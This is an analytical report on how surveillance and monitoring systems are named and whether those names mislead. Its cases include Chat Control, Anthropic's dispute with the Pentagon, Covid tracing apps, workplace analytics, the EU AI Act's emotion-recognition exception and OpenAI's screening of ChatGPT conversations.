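No published experiment appears to have compared the two sides' wordings. The nearest evidence is YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), which asked 1,003 US adult citizens in June how often technology companies should share consumers' data with various agencies that request it. For the FBI, 35% answered "always" or "usually" and 16% "never". For Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 27% answered "always" or "usually" and 31% "never". Support evidently depended on which agency was asking, and the phrase "all lawful purposes" names no agency. But sharing a company's customer data is different from analysing records that the government already has, so these answers are a poor guide to opinion on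 the Anthropic dispute.

### Do counter-names correct or mislead?

The case for counter-names is that officials name a power first and have no reason to mention the unpopular part. "Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse" states the law's purpose without saying how it would work, so a parent might support it and never learn that it could involve a search of family photos. "Chat Control" at least makes clear that the law concerns private conversations. "All lawful purposes" is even less informative than the regulation's title because it doesn't name a single use, whereas Anthropic's phrase gave the public a concrete possibility to consider.

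A counter-name can also force officials to explain themselves. Germany's ministers had to say whether they supported chat control, and Parnell had to say whether the Pentagon wanted mass surveillance. Their answers were incomplete, but critics can now hold them to what they said.

One counterargument is that critics choose their names selectively too. "Chat Control" omits the abuse that the law is meant to stop, along with its less controversial parts, such as the duty to assess risks and a new EU centre to protect children. The name is also harsher in English than in German. "Kontrolle" usually means an inspection, as in "Passkontrolle" (passport check), whereas "control" suggests that the government would decide what people may write, a power the 2022 proposal would not have given it.

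The counter-name described the most contested power in the 2022 text fairly accurately, because a detection order could have led to the inspection of everyone's messages on a service, including encrypted ones. It is less accurate about the temporary law now in force, under which companies decide whether to scan and encrypted messages are exempt. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* notes that the name still makes many people think of governments ordering apps to scan encrypted messages. A Signal user might wrongly believe that the EU already allows this. The Irish proposal could make the name more accurate again.

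The name "Chat Control" also covers the Parliament's plan for warrants against individual suspects, even though many opponents of "Chat Control" prefer that plan. Similarly, bills named after one company, Flock, would regulate license plate readers in general.

Anthropic's phrase "mass surveillance" was more a warning about what a permission might allow than a description of a Pentagon programme. The department denied any such plan, and nobody can check a broad permission by inspecting a machine, as an engineer could check a camera. But a later administration could use the same permission differently without changing the contract. People would be misled if they took Anthropic's phrase to mean that the Pentagon was already doing this with Claude, or if they assumed from the Pentagon's phrase that a lawful use must be narrow.

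## Monitoring named for health, safety and wellbeing

Covid phone apps, school software, workplace analytics and AI chat services monitor people under names that suggest health, safety or help. In an American experiment, changing the name of a Covid app did not detectably change people's willingness to install it. In Singapore, very few people left a health app after learning that the police could obtain its data. Wording can matter more in law than in surveys. EU rules let employers use AI to infer their staff's emotions for "medical or safety reasons", but not to look after their general wellbeing.

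| System | Name | What it collects | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google's Covid system | Contact tracing, then exposure notification | Random codes from nearby phones | Mainly the user's own phone, which looks for matches |
| Singapore's Covid app and token | TraceTogether | An encrypted record of nearby devices, kept for 25 days | Contact tracers, and the police for serious crimes |
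| School monitoring software | Student safety software | Pupils' documents, messages and searches on school accounts | School staff and, for some products, the supplier's reviewers |
| Microsoft's workplace analytics | Productivity Score, then Adoption Score | Use of e-mail, chat, meetings and shared files | Managers, without employees' names since December 2020 |
| OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT | "Safeguards" and "safety work" | Conversations that may break its rules | OpenAI's reviewers, and the police if they judge a threat serious enough |

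### "Contact tracing" becomes "exposure notification"

On 10 April 2020, Apple (2020) announced that it was working with Google on "contact tracing technology". Phones that spent time near each other would exchange random codes over Bluetooth. If one phone's owner later reported a positive COVID-19 test, the other phone would match the code and display a warning. By the end of the month, the companies were calling the system "exposure notification".

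They said the new name was a better description, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Assorted Updates on Contact Tracing and Exposure Notification Apps*. In ordinary contact tracing, health officials find the people an infected person has met, then test, treat and advise them. The phone system only warned people. BuzzFeed News' *What Are Exposure Notifications, And How Are They Different From Contact Tracing* calls the distinction confusing but important, because many officials said they needed contact tracing most.

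The new name was therefore more accurate, and it sounded less intrusive. But the companies announced stronger privacy protections at the same time, so nobody could have credited a fall in criticism to the name alone. The old name also persisted. The BuzzFeed reporter admitted calling the project "contact tracing", largely because the companies had done so first.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested both names in *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent read a short news article about a hypothetical app. The researchers randomly varied six features of the app: its name, its developer, where it stored data, when it would expire, how many people had to use it, and whether it used GPS or Bluetooth. The 1,883 respondents who owned smartphones then rated how likely they were to install the app, from 0 to 100.

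The average rating was 47, and the name had no significant effect. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 35 points, which is typical of such scales, the margin of error on the difference in average ratings between the names would be about 3 points. The study could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

The test had two weaknesses. Respondents had already answered questions about Covid policies, and four-fifths had been asked about traditional contact tracing, so the older term was probably still in their minds when they read the article. Both names are also rather dry, and a comparison of "health protection app" with "contact surveillance app" might have produced a larger difference.

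Only where the data was stored made a significant difference. Respondents were 5.4 points more likely to install an app that kept data on users' phones than one that kept it on a central server. But they had also read in the article that data was "better protected" on phones and "less protected" on a server, so they were responding to that judgment about protection as well as to the storage location.

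An expiry date made no significant difference, although it guards against indefinite monitoring. It also didn't matter whether the app tracked users' locations by GPS or used Bluetooth without tracking them. Some respondents may not have understood the descriptions. Every article explained that the app would not identify people by name, yet 31% thought it would send them the names of infected contacts. Respondents could reread the article while they answered, but on average they judged only 3.2 of five statements correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

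A public health purpose didn't make every kind of monitoring popular, either. The same survey asked about nine policies to limit the virus. Average support ranged from 65 out of 100 for compulsory temperature checks to 38 for letting health workers see infected people's card payments. Support for phone apps averaged 49.

The institution behind an app may sometimes matter more than its technical design. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked people in Britain to choose between pairs of apps. Respondents preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one, the opposite of the American preference. Reminding them about data breaches did not significantly change their choices. In the American experiment, however, it made no significant difference whether the developer was a health agency, a state government,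 a university or Apple and Google.

People can also recognise surveillance when its name doesn't include the word. *Early Perceptions of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps in German-Speaking Countries* describes interviews from spring 2020 in which participants saw the apps as tools of government surveillance. Some disliked them for that reason, but others thought the surveillance was justified because it could help contain the virus without many further restrictions.

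### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020 and later gave out tokens that did the same job. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that the device recorded which other users had been nearby, but not where they were. It encrypted the record and deleted it after 25 days. According to Vulcan Post (2021), he had promised in June 2020 that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period."

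The promise was wrong because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data, and TraceTogether had no exemption. On 4 January 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of the Code when he made the promise.

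By the end of that week, the government had admitted its error. According to the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government would pass a law to limit police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told Parliament that the police had asked for the data only once by then, to investigate a murder in May 2020. They learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

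The disclosure caused an outcry, but few people left TraceTogether. Mothership (2021) reports that in the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined. Balakrishnan inferred that Singaporeans knew he had misspoken but trusted the system and the police. By the end of April, about 92% of the population over the age of six had joined and only 1,155 people had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021).

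These numbers are weak evidence of trust because people had other reasons to join. The government had announced in October 2020 that public venues would require TraceTogether check-ins, and that it would relax social restrictions once 70% of the population had joined. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* suggests that such entry rules were the likely reason for the high uptake. People could also switch off Bluetooth in protest, so that the app recorded nothing, and still be counted as participants.

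*Determinants of the acceptance and adoption of a digital contact tracing tool* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence of opinion, from survey interviews with 3,943 patients and visitors at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021.

| Period | Willing to use TraceTogether | Already using it |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2020 | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| November to December 2020 | 83.3% | 63.9% |
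| January to February 2021, after the disclosure | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Willingness didn't fall after the disclosure, but it might have risen further without the disclosure. The researchers interviewed different people in each period, and people at a hospital may worry about infection more than others. About half the respondents had reservations about the data TraceTogether collected. They were less willing than the others to use TraceTogether in all three periods, and the gap appeared widest after the disclosure, though the change could be due to chance.

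Interviews in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* suggest that trust can outweigh what people believe about a system. A 50-year-old woman thought the app tracked her location and disliked that, but installed it because she trusted the government. A 24-year-old woman who distrusted the government mentioned the police disclosure and asked, "What if this thing is tracking me 24/7?" The app did not record location, but the official description had not convinced either woman of this.

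### How data outlives its first purpose

Function creep, the use of data for new purposes, is tempting because collecting data, such as records of who met whom, often costs much more than reusing it. The new purpose can also be a good one, such as solving a murder, and few officials would want to explain why the police had ignored the evidence.

TraceTogether is an unusual example because the police had the legal power to obtain its data from the start. Their use of the data went beyond what Balakrishnan had announced, but it was legal. Parliament narrowed the power by law in February 2021. Until then, the police could ask for the data when investigating any crime.

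The main problem with TraceTogether was its stated purpose, not its name. The name describes the act, tracing, fairly plainly, and it remained accurate when the police did the tracing. A name that states only a purpose, such as "health app", would have become less accurate as soon as the police used the data.

The app's design limited function creep more reliably than the minister's promise. The app deleted data automatically, so the police could usually look back only 25 days. Apple and Google's design limited function creep further, because the codes on a phone were random and the companies did not link them to a register of users. TraceTogether users registered with an identity or contact number, so the government could connect its records to names.

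Singapore ended the programme in January 2024. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information reported in *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) that the government had deleted all the personal data except what related to the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction. The police had reported that they obtained no useful data from the suspect's phone, so the retained records may come from someone else's device. The amount of data is very small, but the police will hold it well past the health app's 25-day limit.

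### From pupils' essays to office e-mail

Many American schools buy software such as Gaggle or GoGuardian under the name "student safety". It scans what pupils write or search for on school accounts and devices, looking for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and alerts school staff. Some suppliers employ reviewers who read flagged passages first and decide whether they are serious.

Like "public safety", the name "student safety" doesn't indicate the method, so a parent may not realise that software could read a private diary entry in a school account. The name could also cover responses as different as a counsellor talking to a pupil who writes about suicide and a head teacher punishing a pupil who swears in a message to a friend. If the school bought the software to prevent suicides, using it to punish swearing would be function creep, even though bullying and bad language can also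 affect pupils' safety.

Workplace software is more often named for performance. Microsoft launched Productivity Score in 2020 to show how an organisation's staff used its e-mail, chat, meetings and shared documents. At first, managers could see figures for named employees, and critics called it workplace surveillance. In December 2020 Microsoft removed the employees' names and said the score was meant to measure how an organisation adopted technology, not how individuals behaved. It later renamed the product Adoption Score.

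The new name fits the product better. "Productivity" implies that the software measures how well people work, but a count of e-mails or meetings mostly shows which tools they use. Microsoft also changed who could see the data before it renamed the product, whereas the Pentagon renamed Total Information Awareness and left its components in place. If employees became less worried about Microsoft's product, the removal of their names from the data is at least as likely a reason as the product's new name.

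An employer that calls its analytics "wellbeing" suggests that the monitoring benefits the person being watched. But the monitoring could have the opposite effect, even when it is meant to measure stress. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work.

Neither the Covid app experiment nor Langer's experiment on software that rates employees tested a name containing "wellbeing", so their results can't show whether the word makes monitoring more acceptable. It might reassure employees who trust their employer and irritate those who don't.

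### When a purpose decides what is legal

In the EU, the stated purpose of a monitoring system can affect whether it is legal. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems intended for "medical or safety reasons". A supplier that wants to sell emotion recognition to employers therefore has a strong incentive to describe it as a medical or safety tool.

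A provider's wording can count as evidence of a system's purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown in sources such as instructions, technical documents and sales material. Advertising a camera system as a way to keep staff happy would therefore make it harder to argue later that its purpose was medical.

The European Commission reads the exception for medical and safety uses narrowly, so a favourable name isn't enough to qualify. In its guidelines, it limits therapeutic uses to approved medical devices. "Safety" covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property against theft or fraud. The use must also be strictly necessary for the medical or safety purpose, and the employer or school should check whether a less intrusive method would work.

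The guidelines exclude "general aspects of wellbeing". An employer may not monitor stress levels across its workforce, and a system that detects burnout or depression remains banned even though depression is a medical condition. An employer could use such information against a worker, and the ban exists partly because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

The Commission gives several examples that show how little a kind purpose may help:

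| System | Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Software that follows the emotional tone of staff video calls, partly to prevent conflict | Banned |
| Emotion recognition that assesses pupils' wellbeing or motivation | Banned |
| Emotion recognition that helps employees or pupils with autism | Allowed for medical reasons |
| Stress detection for workers who handle dangerous machines or chemicals | Allowed if stress poses a specific danger |
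| Software that warns a driver or pilot about fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is not an emotion |

An employer that measures stress around dangerous machines is not allowed to use the results to judge a worker's performance. This rule is meant to prevent function creep. It applies to data the employer collected legally and for a good reason, which is when a second use would be most tempting.

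Under the guidelines, a supplier also can't avoid the ban by calling anger an angry "attitude". The Commission still regards software as inferring an emotion if it draws that conclusion from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. An employer would break the ban by using software that detects anger from an employee's tone of voice, as the call-rating software in Langer's scenario might.

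The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. It counts the way someone types as biometric, but not the meaning of what they write. A school therefore could not use typing rhythm to detect a pupil's sadness, but the ban would not cover software that inferred the same sadness from an essay. Much "student safety" software works on text. Other laws, including data protection rules, would still apply to this software.

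This limit may not hold, because the ban itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes that condition from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system". The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. If the court rejected the Commission's reading, software that detects emotions in pupils' writing could become illegal without any change in the law.

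Lawyers can also disagree about the word "emotions". The Commission extends the ban to systems that infer intentions, because the separate definition mentions both emotions and intentions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban does not mention intentions and seems narrower than the definition. The difference could matter for a camera sold as able to predict that a pupil is about to attack somebody. The school would probably need to rely on the safety exception under the Commission's reading, but under the narrower one the supplier might escape the ban by saying that the camera predicts actions, not feelings.

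### Has the exception changed?

The exception has not changed since the ban began to apply in February 2025. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the ban and its exception with the same wording as before. The amendments added new prohibitions, including one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still lists the February 2025 guidelines and notes that they don't cover the new prohibitions.

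In May, the European Commission reviewed whether the list of bans needed to change. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation with 547 responses. Several respondents wanted a wider ban on emotion recognition, for example in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one but marked the subject for further consideration.

The report also states that "a significant number" of respondents considered the existing bans sufficient, but a footnote explains that the Commission included people who had left the question blank. Someone who had answered only the questions about another part of the law therefore counted as satisfied with the bans. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additions, and some of the rest expressed no view.

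It is also too early to judge how well the bans work. The enforcement rules began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so regulators have had very little time to test doubtful claims of "safety" by employers and schools.

Outside workplaces and schools, the word "wellbeing" can have the opposite legal effect. An employer would want to call its emotion recognition "medical" to escape a ban, but a chatbot company might prefer "wellbeing" because it can help the company avoid regulation. The report discusses emotional support chatbots that are "presented as wellbeing tools, rather than as medical devices". A chatbot advertised as a treatment for a specific mental health condition would probably have to meet the EU's strict rules for medical devices. One marketed for general wellbeing may avoid those rules, although the two could hold very similar conversations.

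### Chat services that look for danger

AI companies scan chatbot conversations for misuse, even when the person confiding in the chatbot may think of the conversation as private. Some of what the companies find reaches other people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described its procedure in unusual detail because of a mass shooting in Canada.

Canadian police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not referred it to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence,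 which was the company's standard for telling the police.

OpenAI has since loosened that standard. Reviewers can now refer a user if they see a potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account under the new rules. After the shooting, OpenAI also found that the suspect had opened a second account, and it promised to improve its detection of banned users who return.

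A looser standard should catch more people who are planning an attack, but the police will also receive reports about more people who are angry, writing fiction or describing a frightening thought. Reviewers see only the conversation and can't visit the person or ask a relative. An error in either direction could be serious.

OpenAI treats self-harm differently from plans to harm others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The company trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of users who want to hurt themselves and direct them to help. When the system detects a plan to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police. But a user in crisis may talk about both, and may not know that mentioning harm to others could lead human reviewers to read the conversation.

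OpenAI emphasises care in its language. *Update on mental health related work* describes training ChatGPT to recognise "signs of distress" and guide people towards "real-world support". O'Leary's letter uses the terms "safeguards", "detection systems" and "human review", but not "monitoring" or "surveillance". The terms it uses describe the steps more precisely than "student safety" does, but a user would have to read the letter to learn them.

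Governments can also ask OpenAI for conversations. In its policy for 2026, OpenAI promises to disclose user data only in response to a valid legal demand or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, of which 146 were for content and 28 were emergency requests.

In the same six months, the company sent 126,597 reports about child safety to the US centre that collects them, about 160 for every government request. One conversation or user could lead to several reports, so the ratio doesn't compare numbers of people. Still, it suggests that a user who worries only about police requests is overlooking a much more common way for information to leave the company. The published figures for requests and child safety reports don't show how many users OpenAI referred to the police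 over threats of violence.

The shooting led to political pressure for more reporting. Canada's AI minister said he was disappointed that OpenAI had not presented substantial new safety measures, and the justice minister threatened regulation. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, understood the wish to hold somebody responsible but warned that making chatbot companies liable for what they fail to report would encourage "heightened corporate surveillance". A company penalized for every missed threat but not for needless reports would have good reason to read more conversations and report more users.

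The ministers and Geist were judging largely the same activity, but their reactions do not show what ChatGPT's users think of it. Users may also judge it differently after a shooting than after a story about police visiting an innocent person. OpenAI promised Canada more transparency about its referrals. A count of referrals would show how often its reviewers contact the police, but only the police could say how many of the reported users had been dangerous.

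## What honest naming requires

A name can mislead people without being false, as "student safety software" may mislead parents. Few laws regulate the names of monitoring systems, though several require organisations to disclose facts that a name leaves out.

### Misleading without lying

The philosopher Jennifer Saul defines lying, roughly, as saying something one believes to be false in a setting where one vouches for its truth, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*. She uses President Bill Clinton's remark about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship," as an example of a statement that can mislead without being a lie. If the relationship was over by then, the sentence was true, but it suggested that there had never been one. A name on its own doesn't assert anything, so it is even further from a lie.

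Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying if the two acts are otherwise the same. Many people think misleading is less bad, and one defence of their view, inspired by Kant, is that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, whereas a misled listener drew the conclusion and so shares the responsibility. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty if the victim walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. Her reviewer is not fully convinced, because people have to form a belief to be misled but can be mugged without doing anything.

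The reviewer's point is weaker when applied to the name of a public system. A resident reading a sign on a camera pole can't ask what the name means, as a listener could in conversation, and often hears the name from neighbours who know no more about the system. The organisation that chose the name also had time to find out what people would take it to mean.

Public disapproval is unlikely to discourage misleading names, because people don't see users of euphemisms as liars. Alexander Walker, who led the research behind that finding, suggests in the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* that avoiding false claims may give a speaker "plausible deniability". *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* similarly argues that coded political language spreads more easily because speakers can deny the message.

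### A criterion for names

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) says that most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as trickery, pressure or influence that bypasses reason. The trickery account fits names best. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to give people false beliefs, draw their attention to things less relevant to the choice, or stir emotions that don't suit the situation. An employer that calls its monitoring "wellbeing" could cause all three errors if staff think the software only offers them help, overlook what their managers can see, and feel grateful.

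Outsiders rarely know why officials chose a name, so a criterion that required proof of bad intent would be hard to use. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by arguing that people manipulate if they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. An official who picked a name because it was popular, and never asked what people thought it meant, could then be at fault without planning to deceive anyone.

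These ideas suggest a workable criterion. A name is misleading if:

- people who know only the name are likely to believe something false about what the system does, whom it watches or what may happen to them;
- the truth would affect whether many of them accept the system; and
- a name of similar length would have prevented the mistake.

The last condition is necessary because every short name leaves something out. The organisation deserves blame if it knew about the mistake or didn't try to find out. A meaningless name, such as the FBI's DCS1000, may help to hide a system, but it is not misleading by this standard because it doesn't give people a false idea of what the system does.

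Suppose that after several attacks on drivers, a city's bus company buys software for the cameras on its buses and calls it "Rider Care". The software predicts from passengers' movements whether somebody is about to become violent and alerts control-room staff, who can call the police or ban the passenger.

The company could ask 500 residents what they think Rider Care does. If most guess that it is a helpline or a service for disabled passengers, they are wrong, and the truth would probably matter to them because the software assesses everybody on the bus. "Passenger Behaviour Alerts" is only one word longer and would prevent the mistake, so "Rider Care" is misleading, even if the company cares about its riders.

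The better name needs checking too. "Passenger Behaviour Scores" would have been just as blunt, but it might have made people think the company kept a permanent score for each of them. "Alerts" avoids that mistake but leaves out the cameras and the bans, so the company would have to mention both whenever it explains the system.

### Four objections

Officials can still be blamed for choosing a misleading name, even though any name pushes people in some direction. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer people's choices, argue that it's unfair to blame someone for influence they can't avoid. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, or at least mention one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a passenger in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle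 him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the bus company can't avoid influencing people, but it can avoid a name that makes them think of customer service. The criterion doesn't require a neutral name. "Passenger Behaviour Alerts" would pass, even though it may sound cold and put some people off.

Another objection is that people are entitled to know a system's true purpose. They are, and a company that didn't mention the attacks on drivers would make its software hard to judge fairly. But the purpose can go in the sentence after the name. The name itself should describe what the system does, because people often see it without any explanation.

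San Francisco law defines a "public safety camera" as a type of "digital recording surveillance system" that films public places to improve safety. The name includes the purpose but not the function, so somebody who heard only the name would not learn that the city's law classes these cameras as surveillance. In March 2024, voters exempted the police's public safety cameras from the city's surveillance technology law, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office report *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). The police chief can now authorise new ones without a policy approved by elected officials. The ballot measure contained several other changes, so the vote doesn't show that the name helped the measure pass.

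Blunt names might also turn the public against useful tools. City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026) reports a working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who found that car theft fell by about a tenth when police agencies adopted Flock's license-plate readers. If a city rejected the readers because of their name, more residents would have their cars stolen. But a name can be accurate without being harsh, and there is little evidence that plain names reduce support much. The word "drone" hardly changed support for drones, and nearly nine in ten Americans accepted the use of "license plate readers" to find missing children.

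If support collapses when people learn what a system does, they had never agreed to that system. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and many would allow an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But there is usually a moral reason to prefer an honest method if one is available. A city choosing a name for a permanent system has months to persuade people honestly, so it can rarely claim it had no alternative.

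The remaining objection is that nobody holds critics to the same standard. Opponents of the bus software might call it "Bus Spies", which could make people think staff listen to their conversations. By the criterion above, that name would be misleading too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation can tempt people with little power, because they may lack other ways to get what they want. Critics who use a misleading name may therefore deserve less blame, but residents would be no better informed.

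Organisations that hold monitoring powers nevertheless have a stronger duty. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Unlike a campaign group, a city council acts on residents' behalf, knows more about the system than they do and can put its chosen name on contracts and ballot papers.

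Some critics, however, hold public office. In October 2026, the city council in Pflugerville, Texas, passed a "SAFE Act" to tighten oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing, after the city had cancelled a contract with Flock (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*). A council that wanted more cameras could have used the same name. Officials who restrict surveillance hold public power too, so they should meet the same standard as officials who expand it.

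### What European rules require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't regulate the names of systems, but organisations that use a vague name must still collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes. They generally may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes, and they must explain what they do with it in "clear and plain language". In 2013, European data protection authorities advised, under an earlier law with a similar rule, that a purpose such as "IT-security" would usually be too vague without more detail. "Safety" would presumably be too vague as well. A separate EU directive sets similar principles for the police but gives them more room to withhold information.

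The bus company could follow these rules and still call its software Rider Care if its privacy notice was clear. Far more passengers would probably see the name than read the notice.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating names, because it applies its own terms to a product, whatever the supplier calls it. "Remote biometric identification" means using AI to identify people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A city can't avoid this category by calling its cameras a public safety network. The system's purpose doesn't change its legal category either, though it partly determines whether the police may use the system live in public places, since the Act makes exceptions for tasks such as finding kidnapping victims.

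"Remote biometric identification" would be a poor name on a street sign, because many people don't know what "biometric" means. More of them would understand "face-matching cameras", though it is less precise. Lawyers and passers-by may therefore need different names for the same system, and officials should state publicly that both names refer to it.

Britain has a public register of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. Each entry has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues write in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* that the register became compulsory for central government in 2024. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives the date as 2025 and reports 125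 entries by spring 2026.

*Designing transparency for government AI* also reports that the government kept a promise to publish entries for all relevant tools its departments had identified by March 2025. This is a supportive account, not an independent evaluation, and it can't show how many tools the departments missed.

The register is probably weakest on AI monitoring powers. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold information that could harm law enforcement, and it only encourages bodies outside central government to take part. Local police forces therefore don't have to publish anything on the register, so residents may not be able to use it to find out about cameras in their high street.

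A duty to publish information doesn't guarantee that people can find or understand it. Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many statements were hard to find or contained little useful information.

### Use policies in American cities

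Many American cities require a description of a surveillance system before they approve it. Departments must usually report on the technology's likely impact and write a policy for its use, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers. Elected officials almost always have to approve the purchase, and many cities also require annual reports. More cities are considering such rules. In September 2026, Cincinnati's council adopted a motion to create guidelines for plate readers, cameras and drones (Steffen, 2026, *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how*).

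These laws make it harder to avoid scrutiny by choosing a mild name. San Francisco's law covers any system designed mainly to collect or process information that could be linked to a person or group, whatever the department calls it. Seattle's chief technology officer must publish a quarterly list of the technologies the city has reviewed, with reasons for each decision, according to the City of Seattle's *CTO Quarterly Determination Reports*. A review can also reveal functions that a name doesn't suggest. In 2020, Oakland's privacy commission found that a tool under review, used for crime analysis reports, could also predict crime. The city banned predictive policing the following January.

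Compliance is patchy, though. San Francisco had approved 53 use policies by August 2024, but 31 technologies that were already in use when the law passed in 2019 still had none, including 22 owned by the police. The district attorney had exempted another 26 technologies, and the sheriff had exempted 22, by certifying that disclosure would obstruct their work.

Some of the published reports also contained very little information. In its report on drones, San Francisco's fire department wrote only that "the technology has been used according to policy." The city's police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had produced, but not how many were correct. San Jose's report for 2023 was much more useful, showing that 64% of 270 alerts were for real gunshots and 19% were false alarms, with most of the rest unresolved. San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee working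 on privacy and AI, while San Francisco had assigned one person to administer its law.

In New York, a 2020 law requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance technology, and the inspector general for the police (OIG-NYPD) audits these policies every year. The police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations the office issued in 2024, though accepting a recommendation does not mean carrying it out. citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025) records complaints at a council hearing that policies remained vague and that the police still covered several technologies with a single policy. This grouping creates a naming problem because the shared title has to be vague enough to fit all the technologies.

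None of this shows whether the rules change what residents think. San Francisco's auditors checked whether departments had followed the law, not whether anyone had read the policies or understood a system better afterwards. The rules do give journalists and campaigners more information, and most residents would probably learn about a policy from those groups.

### Disclosure by pollsters

Professional bodies for pollsters, such as the American Association for Public Opinion Research and the British Polling Council, require their members to disclose the exact wording of questions when they publish results. Readers can then see whether a pollster asked about "public safety cameras" or "surveillance cameras". The rule doesn't stop a pollster from choosing a loaded name, and it doesn't bind firms that haven't joined. News reports also often leave out the wording. In Seattle, readers could judge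 the business groups' camera poll because a local journalist had printed the whole question.

### Is poor communication the main problem?

Poor communication may explain some opposition to police technology, because residents may not know about a system's safeguards and may overestimate what it can do. Some supporters of the technology think this is the main problem, but if it were, better-informed people should be more supportive. In Portland, people who already knew about gunshot detectors were more likely to oppose them. Concern about misuse also has a real basis in reports that officers used plate readers to track former partners.

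City Journal, a magazine from the conservative Manhattan Institute, put the phrase "PR problem" in the title of its August 2026 article on police technology, but the article argues that the police need strong safeguards to prevent abuse and win the public's trust. It also describes a meeting of 13 police agencies, two-fifths of which had given no AI-specific training. Several participants had found their agencies using AI that nobody had formally approved. Thirteen agencies are too few to represent American policing, but any agency that doesn't know what software it has can't describe that software honestly.

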